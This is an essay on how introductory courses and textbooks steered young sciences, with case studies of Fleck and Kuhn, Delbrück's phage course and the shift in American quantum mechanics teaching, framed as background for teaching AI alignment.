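# How introductory courses and textbooks shaped young research fields, and what follows for teaching AI alignment

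## How can an introductory course steer a field's research?

An introductory curriculum is the set of textbooks, courses, reading lists and exercises through which most newcomers first learn about a field. In an old field such as astronomy, it mostly teaches results that few astronomers dispute. In a young field, researchers still disagree about what the main problem is and which methods are acceptable, so whoever writes the first course has to choose among their answers. Historians and sociologists of science have argued since the 1930s over how far such choices shape later research. The question now applies to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because its researchers began teaching standard courses while they still disagreed about the nature of the problem.

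Electricity research in the early eighteenth century shows what a young field looks like. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) found almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some treated attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena and put off studying conduction. Others began with conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. They ran real experiments, and most of them read each other's work, but they lacked a common problem framing, which is a way of stating the problem that also settles what counts as progress on it. The field instead had pluralism, meaning that several rival approaches had followers at the same time. That ended between about 1740 and 1780, after Benjamin Franklin's theory won over nearly everyone and the profession began to ignore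 the few who held out.

Franklin's contemporaries had no textbooks in the modern sense of books that cover a whole subject systematically for students. Such books became central to classrooms only between the late eighteenth and the mid-nineteenth century (Simon and García-Belmar, 2016, *Education and Textbooks*). Before that, according to Kuhn, newcomers learned a field's legitimate problems and methods from classics such as Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's book on electricity.

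### Fleck and Kuhn on training

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, published the first detailed account of how training shapes what scientists see. His 1935 book, *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, traces the concept of syphilis and the invention of a blood test for it. Fleck called a group of people who exchange ideas a "thought collective", and its shared way of perceiving and reasoning a "thought style". *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache*, by Engler, Renn and Schemmel, quotes his definition of a thought style as a readiness to perceive in a particular direction. A thought style also includes common problems, common methods and judgements that the group finds evident.

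The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* describes how a newcomer acquires a field's thought style in stages. The newcomer first reads popular books, which leave out the hedges that specialists use with each other, so "it seems that" becomes "science has proven". Textbooks and supervised experiments come next. By the time students face an open problem, they perceive much as their colleagues do. A layperson in the same laboratory would write a long description full of incidental details and miss what matters. Fleck therefore thought that training makes expert observation possible. Training also produces blind spots, which are questions or phenomena that it makes hard to see or unrewarding to study.

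Fleck made the bolder claim that a handbook, the book that sums up a field for its students, guides the field's later research. *Pedagogy and Research* (Badino and Navarro, 2013) reproduces the passage. Because journal papers contradict one another, Fleck argued, the writer of a handbook cannot simply collect them, and has to select and arrange them like stones in a mosaic. The plan behind the arrangement then governs which concepts count as basic, which methods are accepted, which lines of work look promising, and even which scientists get prominent positions and which are forgotten. Fleck supported this with medical history and his own years in laboratories, but he did not compare people who had learned from different handbooks. Nobody can test his further claim, which may be true, that medicine would have arrived at a different but equally coherent system of knowledge if researchers had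 given enough support to a rival idea about the cause of syphilis.

Kuhn, a physicist who turned to history, acknowledged that Fleck had anticipated many of his ideas. He gave the name "normal science" to research that builds on past achievements which a community accepts as its foundation. In a postscript of 1969 he added the term "exemplar" for the solved problems that students learn to copy when they meet new ones. His main illustration is Newton's second law, $f = ma$ (force equals mass times acceleration). For a falling body the law becomes

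$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $s$ the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length $l$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical it becomes

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}.$$

A student can know $f = ma$ by heart and still be unable to derive the pendulum equation, because the law doesn't specify how to find the force and acceleration in a swinging weight. Kuhn noted that students often understand a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at its end until they see them as like problems they have already met. Researchers work in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as like a pendulum, Christiaan Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the flow as like Huygens's pendulum. Exemplars clearly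 help people make discoveries, though they may hinder work on questions that resemble none of them.

Kuhn considered scientific education narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps orthodox theology, but immensely effective for work within a tradition. He thought it prepared people poorly for a crisis. A scientific community could tolerate this, in his view, because someone young or new to the field usually supplies the fresh approach, and because rigid expectations make it obvious when something has gone wrong. He also considered textbooks systematically misleading as history. For example, chemistry texts credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element, but Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional idea in order to argue that no such thing exists.

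Kuhn also held that scientists write textbooks only after a revolution has ended. If so, a textbook can keep a field narrow but cannot be what narrowed it. Badino and Navarro dispute this order with cases from early quantum physics, where authors wrote textbooks in the middle of the upheaval. One case concerns specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given quantity of a substance by one degree. Traditional treatments started with gases and left solids as an unexplained anomaly. In 1907 Albert Einstein explained the behaviour of solids with the quantum hypothesis, and in 1913 the chemist Otto Sackur published a textbook that started with solids, which put his own research agenda at the front of the subject. Arnold Sommerfeld's *Atombau und Spektrallinien* ("Atomic Structure and Spectral Lines") promoted its author's agenda more widely. Badino and Navarro consider Sommerfeld's teaching crucial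 in making atomic theory and spectroscopy, the study of the light that atoms emit and absorb, the main problem of quantum theory. The American physicist John Van Vleck complained that spectroscopy was getting too much attention at the expense of other interesting problems. There is good evidence of what these textbook writers wanted, but weaker evidence of what their readers went on to do, and Sommerfeld taught so many students in person that the effect of his book is hard to separate from the effect of his teaching.

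### Five channels

Fleck and Kuhn wrote mainly about perception, but teaching could also influence research by changing how much effort different kinds of work take and how they affect careers. There are at least five channels, and each would leave different evidence. To compare them, suppose a few dozen researchers have begun to study why people in cities sleep badly. Some blame noise, some light and some working hours.

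Courses usually introduce vocabulary early, and definitions determine which cases students group together. Kuhn retold a story about an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Suppose the standard course on city sleep defines bad sleep as waking often during the night. A night-shift worker who gets four unbroken hours then counts as a good sleeper, and researchers who blame working hours for bad sleep lose one of their best cases, even though no one has yet argued against their view.

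Worked examples steer research more than definitions do, because they also show what an answer looks like. Every student of city sleep might start by plotting awakenings against street noise and fitting a curve. A graduate of the course who then studies a city with hot summers plots awakenings against temperature. The question of why a family goes to bed at two in the morning has no obvious curve to fit, so the graduate may never take it up and may have no opinion on whether it matters.

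A course's tools and materials can steer even people who reject everything the teacher believes. Kuhn counted instruments among his exemplars, but the time and money they save would be enough to have this effect. Suppose a course comes with a cheap sound recorder and a set of recordings from 400 bedrooms. A graduate can use these to finish a study of noise in a month, while a study of shift work takes a year of negotiation with employers, so even someone convinced that working hours matter most may publish on noise.

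An introductory course can change a field through selection, by influencing which students stay, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 students enrol, 50 interested in sound and 50 in working life, and all the exercises are in acoustics. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second finish, the share of students interested in sound rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A survey comparing beginners with graduates would seem to show that the course changed students' interests, even though every student kept the same ones. Kuhn described a harsher form of selection that occurs when a field unites around a new view. People who will not fit their work to that view continue alone or join another group, and historically they often stayed in philosophy departments.

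The last channel is access to jobs and mentors, which affects people who want to stay in the field but can't find a place in it. Suppose the lecturer on city sleep also runs the only large laboratory and fills its three posts from the best final projects. A student who writes about shift work gets a high mark, but nobody on the staff knows enough to supervise the topic further. The lecturer hires three students who wrote about noise, and ten years later they are choosing the next recruits.

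### The view that textbooks only keep a record

Perhaps the noise researchers were right, and the course filled up with acoustics because the evidence supported them. The historian of physics David Kaiser (2013), in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a volume on early quantum textbooks, calls the general form of this view the "pith-ball" approach. A pith ball is a light charged ball that reveals the shape of an electric field. On this view, a textbook likewise reveals where researchers' ideas stood at a certain date but doesn't affect them. Much supports this view. Physicists have long announced important results in journals and at conferences rather than in textbooks, and the view fits Kuhn's order of events, in which the textbook comes last.

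Kaiser replies with the example of three books that came out of courses at Cambridge, often taught in the same semester. Paul Dirac's *Principles of Quantum Mechanics* (1930) nevertheless differs greatly from the two by George Birtwistle, *The Quantum Theory of the Atom*, which came out in 1926, and its 1928 successor, *The New Quantum Mechanics*. Kaiser adds that many physicists worked out quantum theory while teaching it, and that historians now find competing assumptions even among close colleagues in those years. If so, the books had no clear path of ideas to record. Something like a path did emerge later, and Kaiser suggests that textbooks and courses helped narrow the alternatives. He compares their effect to what physicists call decoherence. A quantum particle need not have a definite path, but repeated collisions with its surroundings can suppress the alternatives until it behaves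 as though it had one.

This is a proposal for research more than a finding. A defender of the pith-ball view could answer that each book recorded what its author knew, since Dirac was working at the frontier of quantum theory and Birtwistle did no research on it. The Cambridge books are even slight evidence against strong steering, because a single university was offering its students two quite different versions of the subject. Physics teaching after the Second World War is a better test, because the theory had largely settled by then but the teaching kept changing.

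### Three tests for any case

Teaching can explain why a field's research narrowed only if the teaching came first. Franklin's theory of electricity fails this test, because Kuhn describes no common training before electricians agreed on it. They came from rival schools, and Kuhn credits their agreement largely to Franklin's success in explaining the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

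One way to test whether a course steered a field is to check whether people who trained elsewhere worked differently. If researchers who never took the course arrived at the same questions at about the same time, the field did not need the course to get there. Historians can compare countries, universities or generations. *Pedagogy and the Practice of Science* (Kaiser, 2005) collects studies of training in places as different as Victorian Britain, interwar Japan and Stalinist Russia. A difference between two groups does not prove that their training caused it, because people often choose where they study, and the students of two schools may have differed before they arrived.

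Money, jobs or evidence could also explain the narrowing, even in Fleck's own example. The German government helped to organise the research that led to the syphilis test, partly to outdo other nations, and the public badly wanted a remedy for a disease it considered shameful. Under that pressure, researchers might have converged whatever their handbooks contained. Jobs are harder to classify because they are also one of the five channels. They count as an effect of teaching when the course decides who gets them. If an employer would have hired the same people for the same work anyway, the money explains the result.

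A case that passes all three tests shows influence, but not necessarily harm. Kuhn thought that agreement made electrical research much more effective. Agreement is dangerous when a field reaches it before the evidence can distinguish between rival views. Formal models give some idea of when to expect this premature consensus.

### AI alignment and its main lines of work

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Newcomers usually meet it as a handful of separate lines of work. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, agency and optimisation are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Scalable oversight is the search for ways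 to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. AI control is work on limiting the harm a model could do if it were untrustworthy. These areas require very different skills. Someone can work on control for years without a theory of what a goal is, and someone in agent foundations may never need to run a model.

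## How did a summer course on bacterial viruses shape molecular biology?

Molecular biologists explain inheritance and other living processes through the molecules that carry them out. The field hardly existed in the early 1940s, and a summer course later trained some of the people who built it. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, started the course in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island in New York. Students learned to work with bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria.

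A phage is a tiny particle made of protein and nucleic acid. When one infects a bacterium, the bacterium typically bursts about half an hour later and releases a hundred or more new phages. This makes phages convenient for studying how genes copy themselves, and the geneticist Hermann Muller had suggested them as a model of the gene in 1922. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993), a memoir by a fellow scientist, Delbrück came to phages by accident. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn fruit-fly genetics, found the jargon too hard, and missed a seminar on phages by Emory Ellis. When he asked Ellis about it, Ellis showed him plaques, clear spots in a layer of bacteria where the descendants of a single phage have killed the cells. Plaques are visible to the naked eye, so researchers can count phages by counting plaques. Delbrück recalled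 that this surpassed his wildest dreams of doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology".

### The treaty and the course

Until 1944, most phage researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory found that its phage burst the host after 20 minutes and another found 40, both could be right about different viruses, so neither result helped to check the other. Delbrück therefore negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After that, if two laboratories disagreed, one had probably made a mistake or used different conditions, and they could find out which. The microbiologist Giuseppe Bertani (2004), in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, adds that shared materials, techniques and names help one generation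 of scientists build on the work of another.

The course began the following summer and ran every year for 26 years. Delbrück was the main instructor for only the first three. Some later courses also change instructors early, by design. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Hayes estimates that well over 400 students took the course, from new PhDs to established scientists. The Danish biochemist Herman Kalckar came in 1945, and the physicist Leo Szilard came in 1947 and then sent others. The biologist Gordon Lark (2015) recalled in an interview that Szilard told him to spend a summer on either the phage course or a course that the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel taught in Pacific Grove, California. Szilard and a colleague eventually chose the phage course for him.

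Physicists had a special reason to be interested in biology. Niels Bohr had suggested to Delbrück that some features of life might be impossible to derive from atomic physics, much as the stability of atoms is impossible to derive from classical mechanics. Erwin Schrödinger spread a similar idea in his short book *What Is Life?*, in which he presented Delbrück's early model of the gene and predicted that the study of heredity would reveal new laws of physics. *Deep Reads*, a guide to histories of molecular genetics, points out that the book doesn't mention phages. The book gave physicists a reason to care about genes, but it was the phage course that gave them an experiment to start with, and its entry test covered skills they already had. Up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology. Some of them had come looking for new laws of physics,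 which never appeared.

### Counting at the bench

The course was practical, and Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, describes it as the start of decades of hands-on training in experimental methods. Phage experiments needed little equipment but a fair amount of arithmetic. Suppose a student mixes phages with bacteria so that there are on average $m$ phages per bacterium, and each phage attaches to a bacterium at random. Some bacteria will get several phages and others none. The Poisson distribution gives the fraction of bacteria that get exactly $k$:

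$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

For $k = 0$ this is $e^{-m}$. When $m = 1$, about 37 per cent of the bacteria escape infection, even though there is one phage for every bacterium. Another 37 per cent get one phage, and 26 per cent get two or more. With $m = 2$ the fraction that escapes falls to 14 per cent, and with $m = 5$ to 0.7 per cent.

The student can also work backwards. If 37 per cent of the bacteria survive and every infected one dies, there must have been about one active phage per bacterium on average, or about 100 million in a flask of 100 million bacteria. If a plaque count gives only 50 million, half of the phages that can kill a bacterium fail to produce a plaque. Delbrück and Ellis used Poisson statistics to estimate this proportion in the late 1930s.

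They also used very dilute samples to study single cells. If a researcher divides a culture among many tubes so that each contains an average of 0.1 infected bacteria, about 90 per cent of the tubes contain none, and about 95 per cent of the rest contain exactly one. The phages that later appear in a tube therefore usually come from a single cell, and the researcher can count how many it released.

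The same style of reasoning produced the group's most famous early result. Bacteria exposed to a phage usually leave a few resistant survivors, and many biologists thought that contact with the phage made them resistant. Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had begun working with Delbrück, realised they could test this by growing many small cultures separately before adding phage. If contact causes resistance, the number of survivors should vary between cultures only as much as expected from random sampling. If resistance comes from chance mutations during growth, the numbers should vary far more. A mutant that appears ten divisions before the test leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while a late one leaves one or two. Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks. The experiments, published in 1943, showed the large variation expected from mutation.

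### The phages that did not kill

The T phages generally kill the bacteria they infect, but many other phages can also lie dormant. In this condition, called lysogeny, the phage's genetic material becomes part of the bacterium's own, and the bacterium passes it on to its descendants until something triggers the production of new phages. A student who worked only with T phages and strain B could not have found lysogeny.

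The Poisson calculation also fails for such phages, because it assumes that no phage reached the surviving bacteria. Suppose there are five phages per bacterium, so less than 1 per cent of the bacteria should escape infection, but 30 per cent survive because many infected cells have become lysogenic. Someone who works backwards from the survivors will conclude that there were only 1.2 phages per bacterium. The exercise is correct for T phages, but here it leads people to mistake evidence of lysogeny for a lower dose of phage.

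Delbrück did not think that lysogeny existed, and neither did most microbiologists in the late 1940s, according to *The Contributions*, a history of French research on the subject (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017). A reasonable alternative was that a culture could go on releasing phages indefinitely if most of its bacteria were resistant but susceptible mutants kept appearing for the phages to infect. Delbrück called this "apparent lysogenesis", according to *Black box of phage–bacterium interactions*, a review of how phages infect bacteria. The idea fitted well with what he and Luria had shown about mutation, and such mixed cultures do exist. Researchers can tell them from lysogenic cultures by adding a serum that disables free phages. A mixed culture can lose its phages after this treatment, while a lysogenic one can still make them.

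Researchers in the tradition of the Pasteur Institute in Paris had been arguing about lysogeny since the 1920s. Jules Bordet, who named it in 1925, believed the bacteria had inherited a metabolic disorder. Eugène Wollman believed the phage behaved like a gene that could pass between cells. In the 1930s, he and his wife Elisabeth broke open lysogenic bacteria with an enzyme and found no phages inside, which suggested that the virus had a hidden form. The Nazis sent them both to Auschwitz, where they died.

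Their friend André Lwoff took up the problem in 1949. He had met Delbrück's group at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in 1946 and liked it, but he never took the course. He would have been an unusual applicant, because he said in his Nobel lecture, *Interaction among Virus, Cell, and Organism* (1965), that he disliked mathematics and statistics: "I like to see things, not calculate probabilities." He also gave a technical reason for studying single cells. If every bacterium in a culture releases one phage, or one in a hundred releases a hundred, the total is the same, so measuring the whole culture cannot distinguish the two cases.

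Lwoff and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann put a single lysogenic bacterium of an unusually large species, *Bacillus megaterium*, in a tiny drop of liquid under a microscope. Each time it divided, they moved one of the two daughters to a fresh drop and kept the other for tests. Over 19 divisions, no phages appeared in the liquid, but the descendants were still lysogenic. The bacteria had to be inheriting the ability to make phages. They could not just have been sharing out phages stuck to the surface of the first bacterium, because it would have needed to carry at least $2^{19}$, or 524,288, of them.

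Gutmann and Lwoff also saw that lysogenic bacteria released phages by bursting, and that neighbouring cells often burst together, as though something in their surroundings had triggered it. With Louis Siminovitch and Niels Kjeldgaard, Lwoff tried to trigger the bursting with one chemical after another, but none worked. They then tried ultraviolet light, and after about 45 minutes nearly all the bacteria began to burst, each releasing about a hundred phages. Lwoff called the dormant form of the virus a prophage.

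Lwoff worked from a different exemplar than Delbrück, one he had brought from his earlier research outside the phage field. As a young man he had studied ciliates, single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs. Each hair grows from a granule, and he and his teacher Édouard Chatton had argued that these granules come only from earlier granules. Loison and colleagues quote Lwoff as saying in 1950 that the granules had been his "model and guide" for lysogenic bacteria.

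### Phage lambda brings the groups together

In Wisconsin, Esther and Joshua Lederberg found a dormant phage in one of the best-studied bacteria in genetics. Lederberg and Lederberg (1953), in *Genetic Studies of Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli*, report that two mixtures of mutant bacteria seemed to be contaminated with phage. The plaques had cloudy centres because some bacteria had survived. Nearly all cultures of strain K-12 carried the phage, which they named lambda, and it had become visible because two mutants had lost it and become sensitive. Laboratories had kept K-12 for more than 25 years, and geneticists had studied it closely since 1944, without anyone suspecting that it carried a phage. A dormant phage becomes visible only when it kills a sensitive strain, and sensitive strains were rare.

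The Lederbergs then crossed lysogenic bacteria with sensitive ones to see how the offspring inherited the condition. It was nearly always inherited together with a gene for using the sugar galactose. In one experiment, 75 of 77 offspring had the same combination of the two traits as one of the parents. The dormant virus might therefore have a fixed place on the bacterial chromosome, but the Lederbergs also considered that a bacterial gene might allow the virus to live elsewhere in the cell.

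By this time Delbrück had changed his mind. In 1951 he and Jean Weigle, a Swiss physicist who had joined him at Caltech, published work on lambda that used Lwoff's ultraviolet method. The Wollmans' son Élie had gone from Lwoff's laboratory to Caltech to study phage genetics with Delbrück, and he returned to Paris early in 1952 to work on the genetics of lysogeny. That year Alfred Hershey, a central member of the American group, and Martha Chase showed that when phage T2 infects a bacterium, its DNA enters the cell and most of its protein stays outside. This result, obtained with the treaty's standard system, helped the Paris group understand that a prophage was the phage's DNA attached to the bacterium's chromosome. Members of the American group began to visit the Pasteur Institute. Delbrück later supervised a Caltech thesis on lysogeny, Lillian Bertani's *Studies on the Establishment of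 Lysogeny by Bacteriophage P2* (1957).

### Who or what caused the delay?

Bordet named lysogeny in 1925, and Lwoff and Gutmann showed in 1949 that bacteria inherit it. The phage treaty came 19 years after Bordet named it, so the treaty and the course can't have delayed the discovery by more than about five years. The actual delay was probably shorter, because there were other obstacles. It is hard to prove that a culture is free of phage, which had made people doubt lysogeny long before Delbrück did, and the Wollmans, two of the people most likely to settle the question, had died.

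The course is the least likely explanation for why most microbiologists rejected lysogeny. It had about 13 students a year in its first decade, so perhaps 65 people had taken it by the end of the summer of 1949. They were too few, and many of them too junior, to have had that much influence. Many of the doubters had also never been to Cold Spring Harbor.

The treaty mattered more because it directed the most active group of phage researchers to viruses in which they could not discover lysogeny by chance. Bertani makes this point but also defends standard materials, which he thinks delay some discoveries only when researchers take the restriction too far. But researchers who used K-12, which was not the treaty's strain, missed lambda too. An agreement to use several kinds of phage would have helped only if someone had also had a suitable sensitive strain and a reason to look.

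Delbrück's authority probably explains why the group had so little reason to look. He was famous for responding to new results with "I don't believe a word of it", and a colleague recalled that "What will Max think of it?" had become a central question for molecular biologists. Lwoff said in his lecture that the new American school had "condemned lysogeny" and made it a heresy. But Lwoff was the man who had proved the school wrong, and he was telling the story for effect 16 years later. In the same lecture he credited Delbrück with a decisive role in virology. He also denied that Delbrück's disbelief was a key reason for taking up the problem. Still, the group recovered quickly, which suggests that opinion mattered more than materials. Delbrück was working on lambda within about two years of the Paris experiments, although T phages and strain B were as useful as before.

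### How much credit does the phage group deserve?

Of some 130 students on the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high proportion, but many had presumably come because phages already interested them, and nobody has compared them with similar people who did not attend. Hayes says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) went further, stating in its annual report that distinguished investigators had often "learned what was important to do" there and gone home to do it. But the laboratory was describing its own success, and it chose its students for their promise.

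Much of the phage group's reputation rests on accounts by its members and admirers. Historians of the French work give the group a smaller role. Loison and colleagues argue that French contributions to molecular biology grew out of traditions very different from those behind most other contributions, including a long-standing belief at the Pasteur Institute that organisms can inherit acquired characteristics. They add that Lwoff and Alice Audureau had found in 1941 that a bacterium adapts to a new food through chance mutation and selection, two years before Luria and Delbrück reached much the same conclusion about resistance to phages. A biologist's memoir, *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, divides the credit between Delbrück's group and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg, two groups that hardly exchanged information.

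Distance from chemistry contributed to Delbrück and Luria's neglect of early evidence about DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues in New York published good evidence that DNA could carry a hereditary trait from one type of bacterium to another. Delbrück and Luria had visited Avery and knew of this work before publication, but it did not change the direction of their research. Caution was scientifically reasonable, since the effect was known for only one trait in one species and most biologists thought DNA was too monotonous to carry complex information. Luria later added that he and Delbrück were not thinking in biochemical terms and reacted against biochemistry, "probably partly unconsciously", so they did not much care whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Their experiments had not shown lysogeny, but they knew of Avery's result and did not think it important. The course's entry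 test, which covered calculus and exponential functions, favoured people who were likely to share their attitude to biochemistry, though it did not keep out biochemists such as Kalckar.

Gunther Stent, a member of the group, thought its main achievement before 1953 was bringing new standards of experimental design, logic and data analysis to microbial genetics. This is probably the best argument for the course, because students could take those standards home and apply them to any organism. By 1968 the laboratory was asking in its annual report whether its summer courses were still worthwhile. Johnston recounts in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that the phage course became Advanced Bacterial Genetics after new methods for copying and moving genes changed the field in the 1970s.

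## Why did physics students stop being asked what quantum mechanics means?

By the spring of 1928, examiners at Cambridge were setting questions on quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles that Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger had published about two years earlier. Students could learn it from two very different lecturers. One of them, George Birtwistle, taught it the way Cambridge had long taught mechanics, by repeating one type of example until students could do it themselves. According to *Teaching Quantum Physics in Cambridge* (Navarro, 2013), in a typical chapter of his first book (1926) he solves a problem with classical methods, sets a constant in the solution equal to a whole multiple of Planck's constant, and compares the answer with experiment. The book covers the older quantum theory that Heisenberg's replaced, but it gives no hint until a rushed last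 chapter that the older theory had failed on several problems. Birtwistle explained those failures in 1928, when he had a new method that could deal with them.

Paul Dirac, who began lecturing on the subject in 1926, opened *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* (1930) with superposition, the idea that a particle can be in a combination of states, and built the mathematics on it. The contrast with Birtwistle's book partly reflects their different audiences. Ralph Fowler, who did much to bring quantum physics to Cambridge, told Dirac that Birtwistle's lectures were for "complete beginners", and Navarro finds none of Birtwistle's quantum students among the people who later developed the theory. This makes the two books weaker evidence of pluralism, but they do show that a teacher could reduce quantum theory to a drill long before US physics classes grew large.

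### What the wave function leaves open

Physicists describe a particle by its wave function, written ψ. Suppose that an electron could be in either of two boxes, and that

$$\psi = \sqrt{0.7}\,\psi_{\text{left}} + \sqrt{0.3}\,\psi_{\text{right}}.$$

Squaring the coefficients gives the chances of finding it in each box, 70 per cent for the left and 30 per cent for the right. Someone who finds it on the left and immediately looks again will find it on the left again, so after the first look the wave function must be $\psi_{\text{left}}$ alone. But the Schrödinger equation, which determines how ψ changes over time, never turns a sum like this into one of its parts. Most textbooks therefore add a separate rule that the wave function "collapses" when someone makes a measurement.

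The interpretation problem is to say what is physically happening. If the electron was on the left all along, ψ is missing something, and a complete theory would need extra quantities, called hidden variables. Albert Einstein thought the theory was incomplete. If the electron was in neither box until someone looked, looking did something that the equation doesn't cover, and it is unclear what counts as looking. Niels Bohr answered Einstein by arguing that physicists can't describe a particle separately from the apparatus that measures it. Most physicists thought this settled the matter. The rival views nearly always lead to the same predictions, so a student can calculate without choosing between them.

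American teachers in the 1930s made students think about what quantum mechanics means. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) draws on notebooks in which doctoral students at Caltech recorded their oral examinations from 1929 to 1969. One student had to give the interpretation of ψ(x) and then answer, "Does the Schrödinger equation describe the rate of change for all time?" A good answer would have to address collapse. The examiner then asked the student to discuss observation in quantum and classical mechanics. At Berkeley, nearly 20 per cent of J. Robert Oppenheimer's lecture notes dealt with such questions.

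By 1953 a Caltech student had complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had not helped at all in the examination. The examiners had asked for standard calculations, and other students advised later ones to memorise and rehearse them. Written examinations at Stanford, Chicago, Columbia and several other universities also shifted towards standard calculations by the mid-1950s.

### Counting students and homework problems

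Kaiser attributes much of this change to the size of classes. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), he calculates that at the growth rate of the 1930s, American universities' annual output of physics doctorates would have taken 18 years to double. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years. Government support for returning veterans began the boom in universities, and fear of the Soviet Union kept it going in physics. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, officials and physicists repeated a claim that Soviet universities were producing two to three times as many scientists and engineers as American ones. The figure covered engineering, agriculture and health but left out the sciences, and in physics the United States was ahead by two to one. Support for veterans and fear of the Soviet Union had nothing to do with how anyone taught quantum mechanics, so the new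 teaching style is unlikely to have caused the growth.

To see whether class size affected teaching, Kaiser collected lecture notes, mostly unpublished, from first-year graduate courses of the 1950s and measured how much of each set dealt with interpretation. He took some class sizes from grade sheets and university registrars and estimated others from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), a set of lecture slides, reports that on average the courses he labels "philosophical" had 12.7 students and devoted 12.8 per cent of their material to interpretation, compared with 39.3 students and 2.6 per cent for the "pragmatic" ones.

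In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaiser warns his students not to take the exact numbers too seriously. *Quantum Legacies* cites only about nine such courses. Kaiser also seems to have grouped them by teaching style. If so, the gap in interpretive material partly reflects how he sorted the courses, and the finding is the difference in class size. Still, the courses differed sharply. Lothar Nordheim, who taught a dozen students at Duke University in 1950, spent two lectures on the double-slit experiment, in which single particles seem to behave like waves. Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students at Cornell and told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

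Kaiser also studied how homework changed. He and several assistants copied every problem from the 33 quantum mechanics textbooks that American physicists published for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979. They sorted the 6,261 problems, including many duplicates, by whether a student had to calculate something or describe a physical effect in words. Only about 10 per cent required a description in words. The share stayed near that level while enrolments grew, then rose to almost half in books published soon after enrolments collapsed in the early 1970s.

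However, a question that has to be answered in words isn't necessarily about what the theory means. One question in Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick's 1974 textbook is whether a blackbody always appears black, which mainly tests whether students know the term. Another is what is wrong with saying that a particle never really tunnels through a barrier because nobody can detect it on the way. The second question is much closer to the Caltech questions of the 1930s, but Kaiser counts the two together.

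### Why large classes favour calculation

Suppose an exam has five essay questions that each take ten minutes to mark. Marking takes 10 hours for a class of 12 and 83 hours for a class of 100. If the questions are calculations that take two minutes each, marking the class of 100 takes about 17 hours. Essays about interpretation are also hard to mark consistently, because the physicists marking them may disagree about the answer.

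Stanford's records fit this explanation well. In the early 1950s, when 10 to 12 graduate students entered each year, the staff wrote notes on how each one did in the oral examination. As the annual intake grew, reaching 37 in 1969, the staff stopped taking these notes, replaced essays with calculations in the written examination, and even considered true-or-false questions. In 1972, only 16 students entered, and 40 per cent of the examination problems included short answers or essays, nearly double the proportion in the previous decade.

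The need for quick, teachable problems also affected who got jobs. In the early 1950s, Berkeley let go of Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory. The department head acknowledged that Good taught and published well, but said that his topic was "not the sort of work that can readily be used for Ph.D. theses". Berkeley had more than 200 physics graduate students, and each needed a thesis topic. Teaching pressure clearly influenced research here, even though nobody had decided that the questions were unimportant.

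Kaiser's comparison of two textbooks is less convincing, because politics could explain their unequal success as well as class size could. Leonard Schiff and David Bohm had both studied with Oppenheimer. Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) reaches the Schrödinger equation on page 21, while Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) reaches it on page 191, after long chapters on what the theory means. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text, largely because of its homework problems, and no publisher reissued Bohm's until 1989. Bohm had refused to name names to a congressional committee investigating communists, lost his post at Princeton, and left the country. Schiff became head of his department at Stanford and edited the series in which his own book had appeared.

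### Money, experiments and success

Military agencies provided 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. The historian Paul Forman argued that this money changed what physicists did. Kaiser replies that Forman does not explain how money changes ideas, and that military work did not prevent people from teaching philosophically. Nordheim, for example, taught that way after directing physics at Oak Ridge, one of the laboratories that built the atomic bomb, and shortly before starting work on the hydrogen bomb. Kaiser also found no correlation between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its graduates found jobs, which counts against the idea that industrial employers drove the change.

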